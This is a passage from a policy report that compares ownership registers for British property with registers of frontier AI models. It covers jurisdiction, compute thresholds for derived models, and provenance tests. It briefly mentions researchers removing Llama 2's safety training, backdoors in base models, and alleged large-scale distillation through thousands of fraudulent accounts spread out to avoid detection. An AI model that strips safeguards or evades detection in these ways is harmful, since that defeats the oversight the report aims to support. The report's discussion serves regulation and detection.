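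Tax Policy Associates' *Who secretly owns Britain?* (2026) found that the human owner was hidden for 44 percent of nearly 100,000 properties, together worth about £190 billion on a rough estimate. That property count is not comparable with the 152,000 of 2023, partly because the land records can list several properties under one title. Unregistered companies owned 9 percent of the properties last bought before 2023 but only 1 percent of those bought in 2025, probably because buyers' lawyers and lenders now insist on registration.

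But companies claiming to have no beneficial owner accounted for 19 percent of purchases in 2025, up from 9 percent before 2023. Tax Policy Associates suspect that weak enforcement has encouraged false statements. Alternatively, the register may have deterred individuals who wanted secrecy, so that investment funds that really have no 25 percent owner make up more of the remaining buyers. The figures fit both explanations, but a random check of the companies making the claim would distinguish between them.

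A few companies can also distort the totals. One Singapore company, whose directors went to prison there for fraud, holds more than 1,000 unregistered British properties, about an eighth of the total. Companies House can do little to make such a company file, although it can keep the company from selling the properties.

### Did it change what people bought?

*The End of Londongrad?* (Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi, 2025) tests whether the register deterred secretive buyers. It compares purchases by companies from tax havens with purchases by companies from other foreign countries, before and after February 2022. If purchases by both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the change in the gap between them measures the effect of the law. Their purchases had moved together for two years before the announcement, which supports that assumption.

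After the announcement, the chance that companies from a given haven would buy any property in a month fell by 5.7 percentage points relative to the other group. Purchases fell by about 3.6 properties a month for each haven, worth £4.8 million. Across 53 havens that comes to £255 million a month, roughly a fifth of what all overseas companies had been spending. However, the estimate drops to about £25 million a month without Jersey, Guernsey, the Isle of Man, Luxembourg and the British Virgin Islands. The researchers also had to estimate the prices of 62 percent of the purchases.

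Western governments imposed sanctions on Russians in the same weeks, which could also explain the fall in purchases. To test this, the researchers removed the havens most popular with Russians one at a time, and most of their results stayed statistically significant until they had removed at least ten. Sanctions probably explain some of the immediate fall, but purchases through havens popular with other groups also fell and stayed low.

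The study found that existing owners mostly kept their properties. The number held by haven companies fell by only about 5 percent relative to the others. The drop was smaller for jurisdictions whose companies had more often kept their owners off the register. This is consistent with owners having little reason to sell if they could remain anonymous, but does not prove it.

The law could also have pushed buyers into British companies. To test this, the study looked for suspicious companies buying property in areas where offshore ownership had been common, using warning signs such as a mass-registration address or a company formed less than three months before the purchase. Most of the estimates were indistinguishable from zero, but under the broader of two definitions of a suspicious company, purchases by such companies in those areas rose by about 1.4 a month, a statistically significant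 increase. The study's conclusion that there was no strong evidence of a shift seems fair. However, the land data did not cover purchases by individuals, so the study could not detect buyers switching from a company to a nominee's own name.

Collin and colleagues had earlier studied an American pilot scheme that recorded the owners of companies buying expensive homes, and found no fall in investment. They attribute the difference between the two countries mainly to the British register being public. The American scheme also checked its data poorly, so two cases are not enough to show whether public access or data checking mattered more. The purchase figures do not show how much of the lost investment was illicit, since some honest buyers also value privacy.

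Parliament strengthened the register's rules in 2023, giving Companies House more power to challenge doubtful information. Since 2025, members of the public have been able to apply for data on trusts. Companies House's *How the Register of Overseas Entities helps to tackle economic crime* (2026) reports that its analysts look for suspicious patterns and pass them to other agencies, and that the tax authority has found more possible cases of non-compliance as a result, but it gives no numbers. Companies still only have to update their entries once a year, so a new owner can stay off the register for almost twelve months.

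### What brings a foreign developer under AI law

Nothing like a land registry records each sale of access to an AI model, so AI laws attach their duties to other things. Under Article 2 of the EU's AI Act, in the text published by the Emerging Technology Observatory, the rules for general-purpose models apply to any provider that places one on the EU market, wherever the provider is based and wherever it trained the model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts access through an online interface, a download, a cloud service or an application as placing a model on the market.

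A provider outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative inside it before placing the model on the market. Article 54, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, requires the appointment to be in writing. The representative must give the Commission's AI Office a copy on request and keep the model's technical documents for ten years. If it believes the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Providers of free and open-source models do not need a representative unless the model poses systemic risk.

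The representative gives officials a contact in Europe and a set of documents they can demand. Like a company-formation agent, though, a representative knows only what its client has told it. The duty to resign and report helps, because a representative that keeps quiet about an obvious breach risks getting into trouble itself.

New York's RAISE Act has a wider reach. According to the New York State Senate's text, it applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in ...". A company in Toronto deploys its model partly in New York if it sells access to a customer in Buffalo, or if it lets anyone download the weights and New Yorkers do. It develops the model partly in New York if its engineers do some of the training work from an office in Manhattan, even if every chip is in Canada.

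A state that regulates conduct elsewhere may face a constitutional challenge, but the Supreme Court has left states a good deal of room. In 2023 it allowed California to ban the sale of pork from closely confined pigs, including pigs raised in other states. New York's act also applies to activity in the state. California's AI law has no comparable clause on scope, and California's courts presume that state laws do not cover conduct wholly outside the state.

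China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They exclude organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there.

### A model that never leaves its developer

Market rules are weakest for models that developers use only internally. Suppose Northlab, a Canadian company with $2 billion in annual revenue, trains a model in Quebec with 3 × 10^26 operations and lets only its own staff use it. The model exceeds both the European and American compute thresholds, but whether either law applies depends on where and how Northlab uses it.

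| How Northlab uses the model | EU AI Act | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| All staff, servers and results stay in Canada | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Engineers in New York help to train it | Does not apply | Applies |
| New York staff use it on servers in Quebec | Does not apply | Probably applies, if remote use counts as "operating" |
| Paris staff use it to write research code | Disputed | Does not apply |
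| It decides insurance claims for a service sold in France | Applies, on the Commission's reading | Does not apply |

The two European entries at the bottom are the hardest. Besides the exclusion for models still in research or prototyping, the Act's introduction says the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that decides French customers' claims fails both conditions, so the Commission would treat it as on the market even though customers never use it directly. The Commission's guidance is not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice would make the final ruling.

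Pistillo (2025) argues in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that the Act may also apply to the Paris researchers. Developers usually build a model into a system with tools and permissions, such as a coding agent, before using it. The Act treats a model as placed on the market once its provider puts such a system into service. It also covers anyone in the EU who uses an AI system professionally, and some foreign systems whose output people use in the EU. On this view, Northlab's duties could begin when its Paris staff start using the agent.

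The main objection is that the Act also exempts systems and models that developers build and use solely for scientific research. Northlab could say that its coding agent exists only for that purpose. Pistillo thinks the exemptions cover some internal uses but not all, and calls the question open. The "purely internal processes" passage seems to favour Northlab if the agent only helps researchers. The argument from the system built around the model is stronger if the agent also maintains products that Northlab sells. The Commission could reduce the doubt by publishing examples of both kinds of use.

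New York's act deals with internal use directly. If Northlab's engineers in Manhattan had helped train the model, the company would have all the duties of a large developer except the transparency report, which is due only when a developer makes a model available to others.

Waiting for a model's release can also leave officials months behind. Pistillo notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and cites a May 2026 estimate by the evaluator METR that internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones. The EU's two-week notification rule can apply well before release, but only to a provider that plans to sell the model in Europe.

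Britain's land register suggests a partial solution. A foreign company that owns land in Britain has to name its owners, even if they have never been there. Similarly, a country could require any developer that sells a model on its market to list every model above the threshold that it or its affiliates hold, including unreleased models and models trained abroad. If France had this rule and Northlab sold an older model there, it would have to list the Quebec model too. The EU's notification duty applies to each model separately and doesn't require such a list.

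Developers would object to revealing an unreleased model to a foreign government, and the objection has some merit. But a list limited to an identifier, the training compute, the date and a contact would reveal much less than a technical description, and the registrar could keep it confidential. Developers might also avoid the market. Meta withheld a multimodal model from the EU in 2024, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment, and a small country would have less bargaining power than the EU. The rule also would not reach a developer that has no sales or staff in the country, so the registrar would need another government's help in that case.

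### Cooperation between registers

Countries have tried three ways of working together on company ownership, and their results are uneven.

Under mutual recognition, one country accepts an entry in another country's register instead of requiring one in its own. This spares companies from filing twice, but the combined record is only as reliable as the weaker register. Britain's land register relies on a similar principle when a foreign company names another company as its owner. Advani and colleagues found that 17 percent of such cases appeared to have no valid reason for naming a company. In another 11 percent, the owners should have been on Britain's main company register, which did not then verify its entries. Tax Policy Associates describe land whose declared owner is a British company that claims to have no owner. A country that recognises another's entry should therefore check that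 it leads to a named person or to a documented reason why there is none.

For AI, recognition could at present work in only one direction, because the Commission lists models while New York lists only developers. New York could accept a copy of a European notification as evidence about a model, but the Commission would learn almost nothing about a model from a New York disclosure statement. McKernon and colleagues recommended national registers that follow common international standards, so that developers could reuse their filings. Countries will find it easier to agree on a standard form before more of them have designed their own.

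Shared identifiers are less ambitious and have a better record. The Legal Entity Identifier, which the G20 countries backed after the 2008 financial crisis, is a 20-character code that stays the same for a company everywhere. More than two million entities have one, largely because financial regulators require it for trading. It can link a company to its parent but does not name the people who ultimately own it. It can therefore supplement an ownership register, but not replace one. Advani and colleagues had trouble with company names because there was no common identifier.

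A model register would need one identifier for the developer, which could be its Legal Entity Identifier, and another for the model. For the model, a registrar could use a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file of weights. Two registrars with the same file will get the same code without having to show each other the file. However, changing a single weight changes the code completely, so a hash cannot connect a modified version to its source. Each modified version would need its own entry that gives the original's identifier.

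Information exchange has the longest record. Since 2017 tax authorities have automatically sent one another details of foreigners' bank accounts under an international standard that more than 100 jurisdictions have joined. Bank deposits in tax havens fell, but the standard did not cover real estate. Research summarised in Open Ownership's *Symposium on systems of financial secrecy* found that an extra $45 billion went into British property between 2013 and 2016, as countries prepared to adopt the standard. About 9 percent of the financial assets that left the havens seem to have ended up there. An exchange between AI registrars that covered only released models would similarly miss models that developers keep for internal use.

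Exchange on request has worked less well. British campaigners asked for ownership data from the UK's Overseas Territories, some of which now open their registers to people who can show a legitimate interest. Transparency International UK reports that the answers listed only the owners on the date of the request, not those at the time of the suspected wrongdoing. Some named another company or a liquidator, and one conflicted with Britain's land register and appeared out of date. Members of Parliament were still complaining about the territories in a November 2025 debate. Parallel Parliament's record of it, *Financial Transparency* (2025), mentions a scam network that allegedly used British Virgin Islands companies to put its profits into a £12 million London mansion. AI registrars could avoid the date problem by keeping and sharing every past version of an entry.

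New York allows its AI office to share incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk with "other governmental entities". The act does not define that phrase, so it is unclear whether it includes a foreign government or the European Commission. The clause does not mention disclosure statements, and the office may need a rule or an agreement before it can send ownership information abroad.

Registrars can usefully compare the Commission's list of models with New York's list of developers without any agreement, because both lists will be public. If a developer on the European list has a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and a customer in New York, but is missing from New York's list, an official can write to ask why. The developer's revenue may be too low to require listing.

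## Fine-tuned, distilled and merged models

A model's hash changes whenever its weights do, so a registrar can connect a modified version to the original only if the modifier declares where it came from. This matters because few companies can afford a frontier training run, while many can take a model someone else has released, train it further and sell the result under a new name. A register would miss these products if it listed only models trained from scratch, but if it required a full filing for every one of them, it would soon hold more entries than its staff could read.

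### How one model becomes another

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of chosen examples. A developer who wants a legal assistant can train a general model on contracts and judgments, which adjusts its existing weights. In reinforcement learning, a related method, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. McKernon and colleagues note that such later training typically takes far less compute than the original run but can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Later training turned GPT-3, which completed text, into the conversational ChatGPT. It also let researchers remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2, whose weights anyone could download.

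Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them number by number. It needs almost no compute and works best when the models share an ancestor, because unrelated models store the same knowledge in different places. Compression makes a model smaller and cheaper to run, for example by storing each weight with fewer digits or deleting weights that matter little. The model keeps most of its abilities even though nearly every number in the file has changed.

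In distillation, developers train a new model (the student) on the answers of an existing one (the teacher). The student can have a different design and need not contain any of the teacher's weights. Distillation requires only the teacher's answers, so an ordinary customer account can be enough.

### Descent compared with ownership

Tracing a model's descent resembles tracing a company's owners, because a model's documentation names, at best, its immediate parent. If model C descends from B and B descends from A, a filing for C that names B leads to A only if B also has an entry that names A. Without that entry, the register can't be used to trace C to A or to any earlier ancestor.

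Records of a model's descent are easier to keep accurate than records of shareholders, because a model's parents never change. A model's weights can also carry traces of their origin, which makes it possible to test for descent statistically.

In other respects, model descent is harder to deal with than company ownership. A merged model may have dozens of ancestors. The original developer also usually has no power over models derived from its own. A parent company can order its subsidiary to answer a registrar's letter, but Meta has no such authority over a stranger who downloaded Llama.

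### Adding up the compute in New York and California

Both American state laws count the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

Suppose a company called Alder trains a base model with 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the 10^26 threshold, and then spends 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the result is a frontier model. Without this clause, Alder could keep each stage below the threshold and file nothing. If Alder planned the later training from the start, it became a frontier developer the day the base run began.

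Suppose Alder releases the base model and an unrelated company, Birch, does the later training. The finished model took the same 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but it is unclear who has to file. The New York State Senate's text defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold. Alder used 9 × 10^25 operations and Birch used 2 × 10^25, both below the threshold. Read literally, the act could therefore treat the model as a frontier model but neither company as a frontier developer, so nobody would have to publish a report about it or tell the state about a safety incident.

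The state could reply that the threshold in the definition includes the original run, so Birch should be counted as using all 1.1 × 10^26 operations. That reading closes the gap but covers far too many people. If Alder's base model had taken 1.2 × 10^26 operations, a student who fine-tuned it over a weekend with 10^20 operations would become a frontier developer and would have to publish a transparency report before sharing the result.

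The state office could try to settle this with a rule that counts the original run toward a modifier's total only if the modifier's own training exceeds a set amount, such as 10^25 operations. Birch would then have to report, but the student would not. If Alder and Birch had planned the work together, the clause on groups acting in concert might already make them one developer.

New York also requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. The act does not define the term, but large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial. Each developer therefore sets its own threshold, though the office can compare the frameworks and question a developer whose test is much looser than the others. Smaller frontier developers must produce the same report but do not have to publish a framework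 or disclose any test.

### The European one-third rule

The EU's AI Act recognises that modification can produce a new model but does not specify when. *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) gives the Commission's answer. Anything the original provider does to a model after the main training run counts as part of the same model, so the provider updates its existing documents instead of starting again. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is later training that uses more than a third of the original compute.

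According to the European Commission's FAQ, whoever becomes a provider by modifying a model has to document only their own changes and the new training data. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that if the original model poses systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the new provider must notify the Commission.

A third of Alder's 9 × 10^25 is 3 × 10^25. Birch's 2 × 10^25 is below that, so Birch is not a provider, but it would be at 3.5 × 10^25.

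The guidelines also cover a modifier that does not know the base model's training compute and cannot estimate it. For a model with systemic risk, the cutoff then drops to a third of the EU's 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Birch would be well over that cutoff, so Alder's secrecy would create work for Birch. A registrar could prevent this by publishing each base model's training compute or giving it to modifiers on request.

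| Who does the later training | New York and California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Alder adds 2 × 10^25 to its own 9 × 10^25 | Frontier model, Alder files | Same model, Alder updates its documents |
| Birch adds 2 × 10^25 to Alder's 9 × 10^25 | Unclear | Birch is not a provider if it can learn or estimate Alder's figure |
| Birch adds 3.5 × 10^25 to Alder's 9 × 10^25 | Unclear | Birch is a provider and must notify |
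| Birch adds 1.1 × 10^26 to Alder's 9 × 10^25 | Frontier model, Birch files | Birch is a provider and must notify |
| A student adds 10^20 to a model of 1.2 × 10^26 | Unclear | The student is not a provider |

If Birch trained Alder's model further in four rounds of 10^25 each, the total of 4 × 10^25 would exceed a third, but no single round would. Orrick notes that the guidelines do not specify whether to add the rounds together, and advises modifiers to keep a running total in case the rounds should be combined.

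The problem is greater if several companies modify the model in turn. If Birch, Cedar and Dogwood each added 2 × 10^25, together they would have added two thirds of Alder's original compute, though no single company would have added more than a third. Cedar might also measure its share against Birch's version, at 1.1 × 10^26, which would raise the amount it could add without filing to 3.7 × 10^25. A better rule would measure all later training against Alder's original run and require a filing from whichever company takes the total past a third. Each modifier would have to pass on the base model's identifier and the running total, which would take two lines in the model's documentation.

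Merging raises the opposite risk, of counting the same compute twice. The guidelines require a provider that combines existing models to include the compute that trained them. Suppose Birch merges two fine-tuned versions of Alder's base model, each trained with a further 10^24 operations. Adding their totals gives 1.82 × 10^26, well above the American threshold. But both totals include the same base run, and counting it once gives 9.2 × 10^25, below the threshold. The registrar can avoid the double count only if it knows that the two versions share a parent.

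*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) proposes that a criterion for regulating modifiers should be a good proxy for risk, easy to measure, hard to game and not too inclusive. The one-third line is fairly easy to measure and leaves out nearly everyone who fine-tunes a model. Its deeper weakness is that it is a poor proxy for risk, because removing a model's safety training takes very little compute. Orrick says that neither the act nor the guidelines settle who is responsible for changes below the line. By implication, the original provider is responsible, even if it had no part in the changes, unless the modifier sells the result under its own name.

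### Distilled models

The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, counted a model as a frontier model if its developer had distilled it from a frontier model and spent more than $5 million on compute, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act*. At $2 an hour for a chip that averages 4 × 10^14 operations a second, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, or one twenty-eighth of the usual threshold.

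The clause would have covered fewer companies than it seems to, because the act's duties fell only on developers that had passed its $100 million spending test. A company that distilled a rival's model for $20 million and trained nothing else would have had no duties under the act. The clause mainly extended the duties of the biggest developers to their smaller models.

The replacement text of March 2026 has no distillation clause. A&O Shearman notes that California's law does not explicitly cover distilled models either. In both states, a distilled model is now covered only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations, and few would reach that threshold.

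For a distilled model, the European guidelines count the compute used to generate the teacher's answers, unless those answers are public, but not the compute used to train the teacher. Suppose a teacher took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and uses 10^12 parameters to produce each token, at roughly two operations per parameter. Generating a trillion tokens takes 2 × 10^24 operations, and training a student with 10^11 parameters on them takes about 6 × 10^23 more. The total is 2.6 × 10^24, about a quarter of the European threshold and 1.3% of the teacher's training compute, although the student may match the teacher on many tasks.

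If a distilled model's compute total included the compute used to train its teacher, almost any new model would inherit the compute of several frontier models, because much of the text on the web now comes from chatbots. A registrar would do better to ask whether the developer deliberately trained on another model's answers, which model it was, and roughly how many tokens it used. These questions do not depend on a compute figure, and a developer who answered them falsely would be making a false statement to the state.

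Anthropic has accused Alibaba of this kind of distillation. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports on a letter in which Anthropic described the largest known attack of its kind on the company, between 22 April and 5 June 2026. In February, Anthropic similarly accused three other Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Fortune, 2026). These are one company's claims about its competitors. Alibaba has not commented on the June letter, and outsiders cannot check how Anthropic linked the accounts to Alibaba.

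Distillation is hard to spot, probably because it can be spread across many accounts. The 28.8 million exchanges described in the letter came from almost 25,000 accounts over 45 days, or about 26 a day per account. A busy paying customer might use the model that much, so a reviewer who checked accounts one at a time might see nothing odd. The pattern appears only when someone links the accounts, just as Global Witness could identify likely nominees only by counting how many British companies each person controlled.

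The compute figure would not reveal it either. At 2,000 tokens each, 28.8 million exchanges come to about 58 billion tokens, which is far fewer than in the example above and would add little to the trillions of tokens in a modern training run.

US law on distillation is unsettled. As of June 2026, export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale (Osmonbekov, 2026). The Atlantic Council describes an April 2026 White House memorandum that treated distillation of American models as a national security concern. It also reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent announced an investigation into Chinese theft of intellectual property in July, after speculation that Moonshot had used American companies' models to train its Kimi K3. A registrar should not try to judge such disputes, but a signed statement about training sources would give the agencies that do judge them a specific claim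 to test.

### Models with undeclared parents

Most public evidence about descent comes from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, which hosts more than two million. Uploaders can name a model's parent in its description, but they don't have to. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg used the descriptions of 1.86 million models to draw family trees, and found that licences tended to become more permissive from parent to child, often in breach of the parent's terms. Descriptions also became shorter and relied more on templates and automatically generated text, so readers learn less about each generation.

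Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues tried to map the whole site in *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (2025). Most models were poorly documented, so they could map only the documented part directly and proposed a method for inferring the missing links. Neither study can show how many developers hid a parent model on purpose, because a blank field may mean the developer trained the model from scratch, forgot to fill in the form or preferred not to answer.

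A register can remove this ambiguity by making the field compulsory and offering "trained from scratch" as an answer. Britain's experience with companies that declared no beneficial owner suggests that many filers will choose whichever answer requires the least explanation. The registrar should therefore ask anyone who claims to have trained from scratch when and where the original run took place.

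Some commercial products also have undeclared parent models. In October 2025 Cognition, an American company that makes coding agents, released SWE-1.5. The company said it had built SWE-1.5 from a leading open-source model, which it did not name. Many users concluded that the base was GLM-4.6, from the Chinese developer Zhipu.

In March 2026 Cursor, another American coding company, launched Composer 2 without mentioning a base model. A user found a label in the software's traffic that pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. Cursor then confirmed that it had built on Kimi K2.5, and a co-founder called the omission a mistake. Moonshot said Cursor had used the model through an authorised commercial partnership, so Cursor had failed to disclose the base model but had not stolen it.

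Cursor also said that about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base model and the rest from its own training. If so, its own training used about three times the compute of the base model, or nine times the EU threshold of one-third. The guidelines describe this threshold as mainly forward-looking, because few modifications met it in 2025. On Cursor's figures, at least one popular product exceeded the threshold within a year. In the EU, Cursor would probably count as the provider of a new model and would have to document its changes.

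Both companies had ordinary reasons to keep quiet, such as marketing or the awkwardness of relying on a Chinese supplier. But if researchers found a security flaw or a hidden backdoor in Kimi K2.5, officials would want to warn everyone whose products are derived from it, and a customer of Composer 2 would not have known the warning applied to them.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

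If a filing omits the parent model, a provenance test can sometimes reveal it. Researchers published several such tests in 2025. Each measures some similarity between two models and calculates how likely that similarity would be if the models were unrelated (the null hypothesis).

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes the simplest method, which compares models' answers. The tester sends the same prompts to the suspect model, the alleged parent and several unrelated models, and records the next token each produces. The statistic is the share of prompts on which two models choose the same token. Any two competent models will often agree, since most would continue "the capital of France is" in the same way. The tester therefore checks whether the suspect agrees with the alleged parent significantly more often than with any of the unrelated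 models.

Suppose the tester uses 1,000 prompts, and the suspect agrees with the alleged parent on 620 of them and with the closest unrelated model on 480. The standard error of the difference is about 2.2 percentage points, so the 14-point gap is more than six standard errors and would occur by chance less than once in a billion tries. If the counts were 500 and 480, the gap would be less than one standard error and would not be evidence that the suspect came from the alleged parent. The tester also has to allow for the number of unrelated models, because more comparisons mean more chances of a false result.

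The method only requires sending prompts to a model, so a registrar could run it as an ordinary customer. Nikolić and colleagues tested it on more than 600 models. It found 80 to 90 percent of the derivatives, and 90 to 95 percent of the models it flagged were in fact derivatives.

Those rates would be worse in routine screening, where few models have a hidden parent. Suppose a registrar screens 1,000 models, of which 20 are undeclared derivatives, with a test that finds 85 percent of derivatives and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. It would correctly flag 17 models and wrongly flag about 20, so more than half of the flags would be wrong. A positive result is a good reason to write to the developer but not enough for a fine.

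A stronger test compares weights. Each layer of a neural network contains thousands of units in an arbitrary order, and shuffling them along with their connections does not change the model's answers. If two models started from separate random weights, the fifty-seventh unit in one has no special relation to the fifty-seventh in the other. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact. The test measures how similar two models are with their units in the original order, then shuffles the units of one many times and measures again each time. If the original order gives a closer match than all of 999 shuffles, the chance of that happening with independent models is one in 1,000.

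Zhu and colleagues ran their tests on all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. The tests are valid whatever data the models were trained on, so a developer could not attribute the result to both models having used the same public text. But the tester needs both sets of weights, so for a closed model the registrar would have to require the developer to run the test under supervision.

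Another test uses the order of the training data. Developers usually shuffle their data at random before training, and a model tends to retain passages from late in training better than those from early on. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues checked whether a suspect model predicted the original model's later training passages better than its earlier ones. An unrelated model should show no such pattern, because the order was random. They tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models, and in all but six cases the probability of getting so strong a match by chance was about one in 100 million or less.

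| What the test compares | What the tester needs | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the same prompts | Access to both models and to unrelated ones | 90 to 95 percent of flagged models were derivatives, and the test found 80 to 90 percent of all derivatives |
| Weights, against shuffled copies | Both sets of weights | Found every related pair among 210 |
| Predictability of training passages, against their order | The base developer's training order, and the suspect's probabilities for chosen text | Very strong evidence in all but six of more than 40 cases |

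The test based on training order depends on records that only the base developer has. A register could require developers to keep a record of the order of their training data for as long as the model is in use. This would cost little and make it possible to settle later disputes.

These tests are weaker when heavy later training has moved a model away from its parent. The answer test covered models of up to 4 billion parameters and the training-order test covered models of up to 12 billion, so their error rates may not hold for today's frontier models, which are far larger. A company that sells access may add filters or instructions that change the model's answers. The exact version of the weight test assumes that nobody has altered the file to hide its origin. Zhu and colleagues built a second version that holds up against deliberate changes, but they could not give it an exact error rate.

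Distillation is the hardest case. The student model starts from its own random weights, so comparing its weights with the teacher's should reveal no relation. Its answers may resemble the teacher's, but they may also resemble those of any other model that learned from the same teacher. Similarity alone does not show which of two models came first or whether both descend from a third, so the registrar has to work that out from release dates and training records.

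A dispute in July 2025 shows the danger of using a test whose error rates are unknown. A group calling itself HonestAGI published an analysis that found a correlation of 0.927 between the weight patterns of Huawei's Pangu Pro model and those of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Huawei denied that it had built its model by further training another company's model. Even a correlation this high means little unless the reader knows how often unrelated models score as high. A registrar should choose its tests and publish their false-alarm rates before it suspects any particular developer.

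### Who should file

The most thorough option is to require a filing for every derivative. This would give the registrar a complete record of which models derive from which, and Williams and colleagues list registration among the light duties that could help regulators learn who modifies models and how. But if officials spent ten minutes on each of Hugging Face's two million models, the work would take about 200 people a full year. Most of the entries would describe hobby projects. Williams and colleagues also warn that such duties burden small companies most.

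The model families proposed by McKernon and colleagues work well for a developer's own versions. However, the proposal should specify that its 20 percent margin for a new full filing is measured from the last full filing. If each new version became the "previous best", five successive increases of 15 percent would double the compute without triggering a full filing. Under the clarified rule, the second increase would trigger one, because the total would already be 32 percent higher.

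Grouping models into families doesn't help much with versions made by other developers. Birch's version of Alder's model has a parent in Alder's family, but Alder did not make it and may not know that it exists.

A register could instead put the duty on the base model's developer. This works if the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers fine-tune through an online service, because it can then see each job, refuse dangerous training data and count the resulting models. In such cases the Commission may treat the base developer as the modifier, since control of the weights is an important factor. CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that responsibility may depend on who has operational control.

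Orrick suggests that developers use contracts that require customers to report modifications and allow audits. This works much less well for open-weight models, because developers cannot track copies after the download. An open-source developer that adds a reporting term may also lose its European exemptions, since the licence has to let people modify the model freely, apart from specific safety restrictions. This matters less for the largest models, because the exemptions from documentation and representation do not apply to models with systemic risk. A bigger obstacle is that a developer cannot easily enforce a contract against thousands of anonymous users.

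An open-weight developer can prepare before release. *New York's RAISE Act* (Klahre, 2026) explains that the first version of the act required developers to test whether others could use the model to make another frontier model in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. The replacement act dropped this test. A register could ask for the results of a narrower test, run on the model with its safety training removed, since somebody will remove it soon after release.

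| Who files | Filings | What the registrar learns | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who makes a derivative | Possibly millions | The whole family tree, if people comply | Too many entries to check |
| Each developer, by family | Dozens | The strongest version of each family | Versions made by outsiders |
| The base model's developer | Dozens | The base model and any modifications made on its own servers | Open-weight models after download |

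Williams and colleagues expect that rules for base developers will be necessary, and would add duties for modifiers if they can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. For a register, this suggests a full filing for each base model, family entries for later versions by the same developer, and a short notice from some outsiders who modify the model. The notice could apply to anyone who brings the total compute used for later training above a third of that used for the original training, deliberately trains a model in a high-risk field such as biological weapons or cyberattack, or removes a model's safety training and distributes the result.

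Few hobbyists would meet any of these conditions. The notice would need only the modifier's name and contact details, the parent model's identifier, the compute added and the purpose of the change. Birch would already know all of this, and Alder would not have to file anything on Birch's behalf.

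## Checking the facts in a filing

A short notice from Birch or a full filing from Alder helps officials only if they can check it. Checking an entry in an ownership register means asking whether the person named is real, whether that person owns or controls the company, and whether the entry is still correct. Proving ownership requires share certificates, contracts and trust deeds, and keeping an entry correct depends on the registrar hearing about changes. Britain began with identity, the easiest of the three to check on a large scale.

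### Britain's identity checks

When Companies House accepted filings without checking them, its register included directors called Jesus Christ and Darth Vader, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026). The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 gave the registrar power to query and remove information. It also introduced identity checks, which began on 18 November 2025, with staggered deadlines over the following year for people already on the register.

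Companies House's *Third progress report on the implementation and operation* (2026) describes the two parts of the check. A person first proves who they are, either through the government's online login or through an authorised agent, such as an accountant, who is supervised by an anti-money-laundering body. The person then receives a personal code and attaches it to each position they hold. By the end of March 2026 Companies House had issued 3.81 million codes. Agents had verified about a fifth of these people, so the system still relies partly on private firms to check identities properly. At that time, the registrar's public list showed 74 suspended agents and 56 whose authorisation had ended.

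The progress figures look inconsistent because they count different things. *Millions of directors still unverified* (Geary, 2026) reports that by the end of June 2026 only 42 percent of people with significant control, 55 percent of directors and 50 percent of members of limited liability partnerships had confirmed a verified identity. Companies House (2026) explains that these quarterly statistics count appointments, so someone with four positions appears four times. Many of the people who had not confirmed a verified identity had also not yet reached their deadline.

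In November the registrar announced in *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (Companies House, 2026) that around 90 percent of live companies had complied. *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (Salvador, 2026) gives the exact figures for 11 November: 88.1 percent of companies had met the requirements linked to their annual confirmation statement, and another 11.4 percent were on a route to compliance or enforcement.

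Suppose Maria directs three companies and owns two of them. She passes the identity check and attaches her code to the three directorships but not yet to the two ownership entries, so only three of her five appointments count as verified. All three companies may still count as compliant, because the confirmation statement covers the directors' checks and owners have separate deadlines. The November percentage therefore does not measure the share of beneficial owners who had verified by then.

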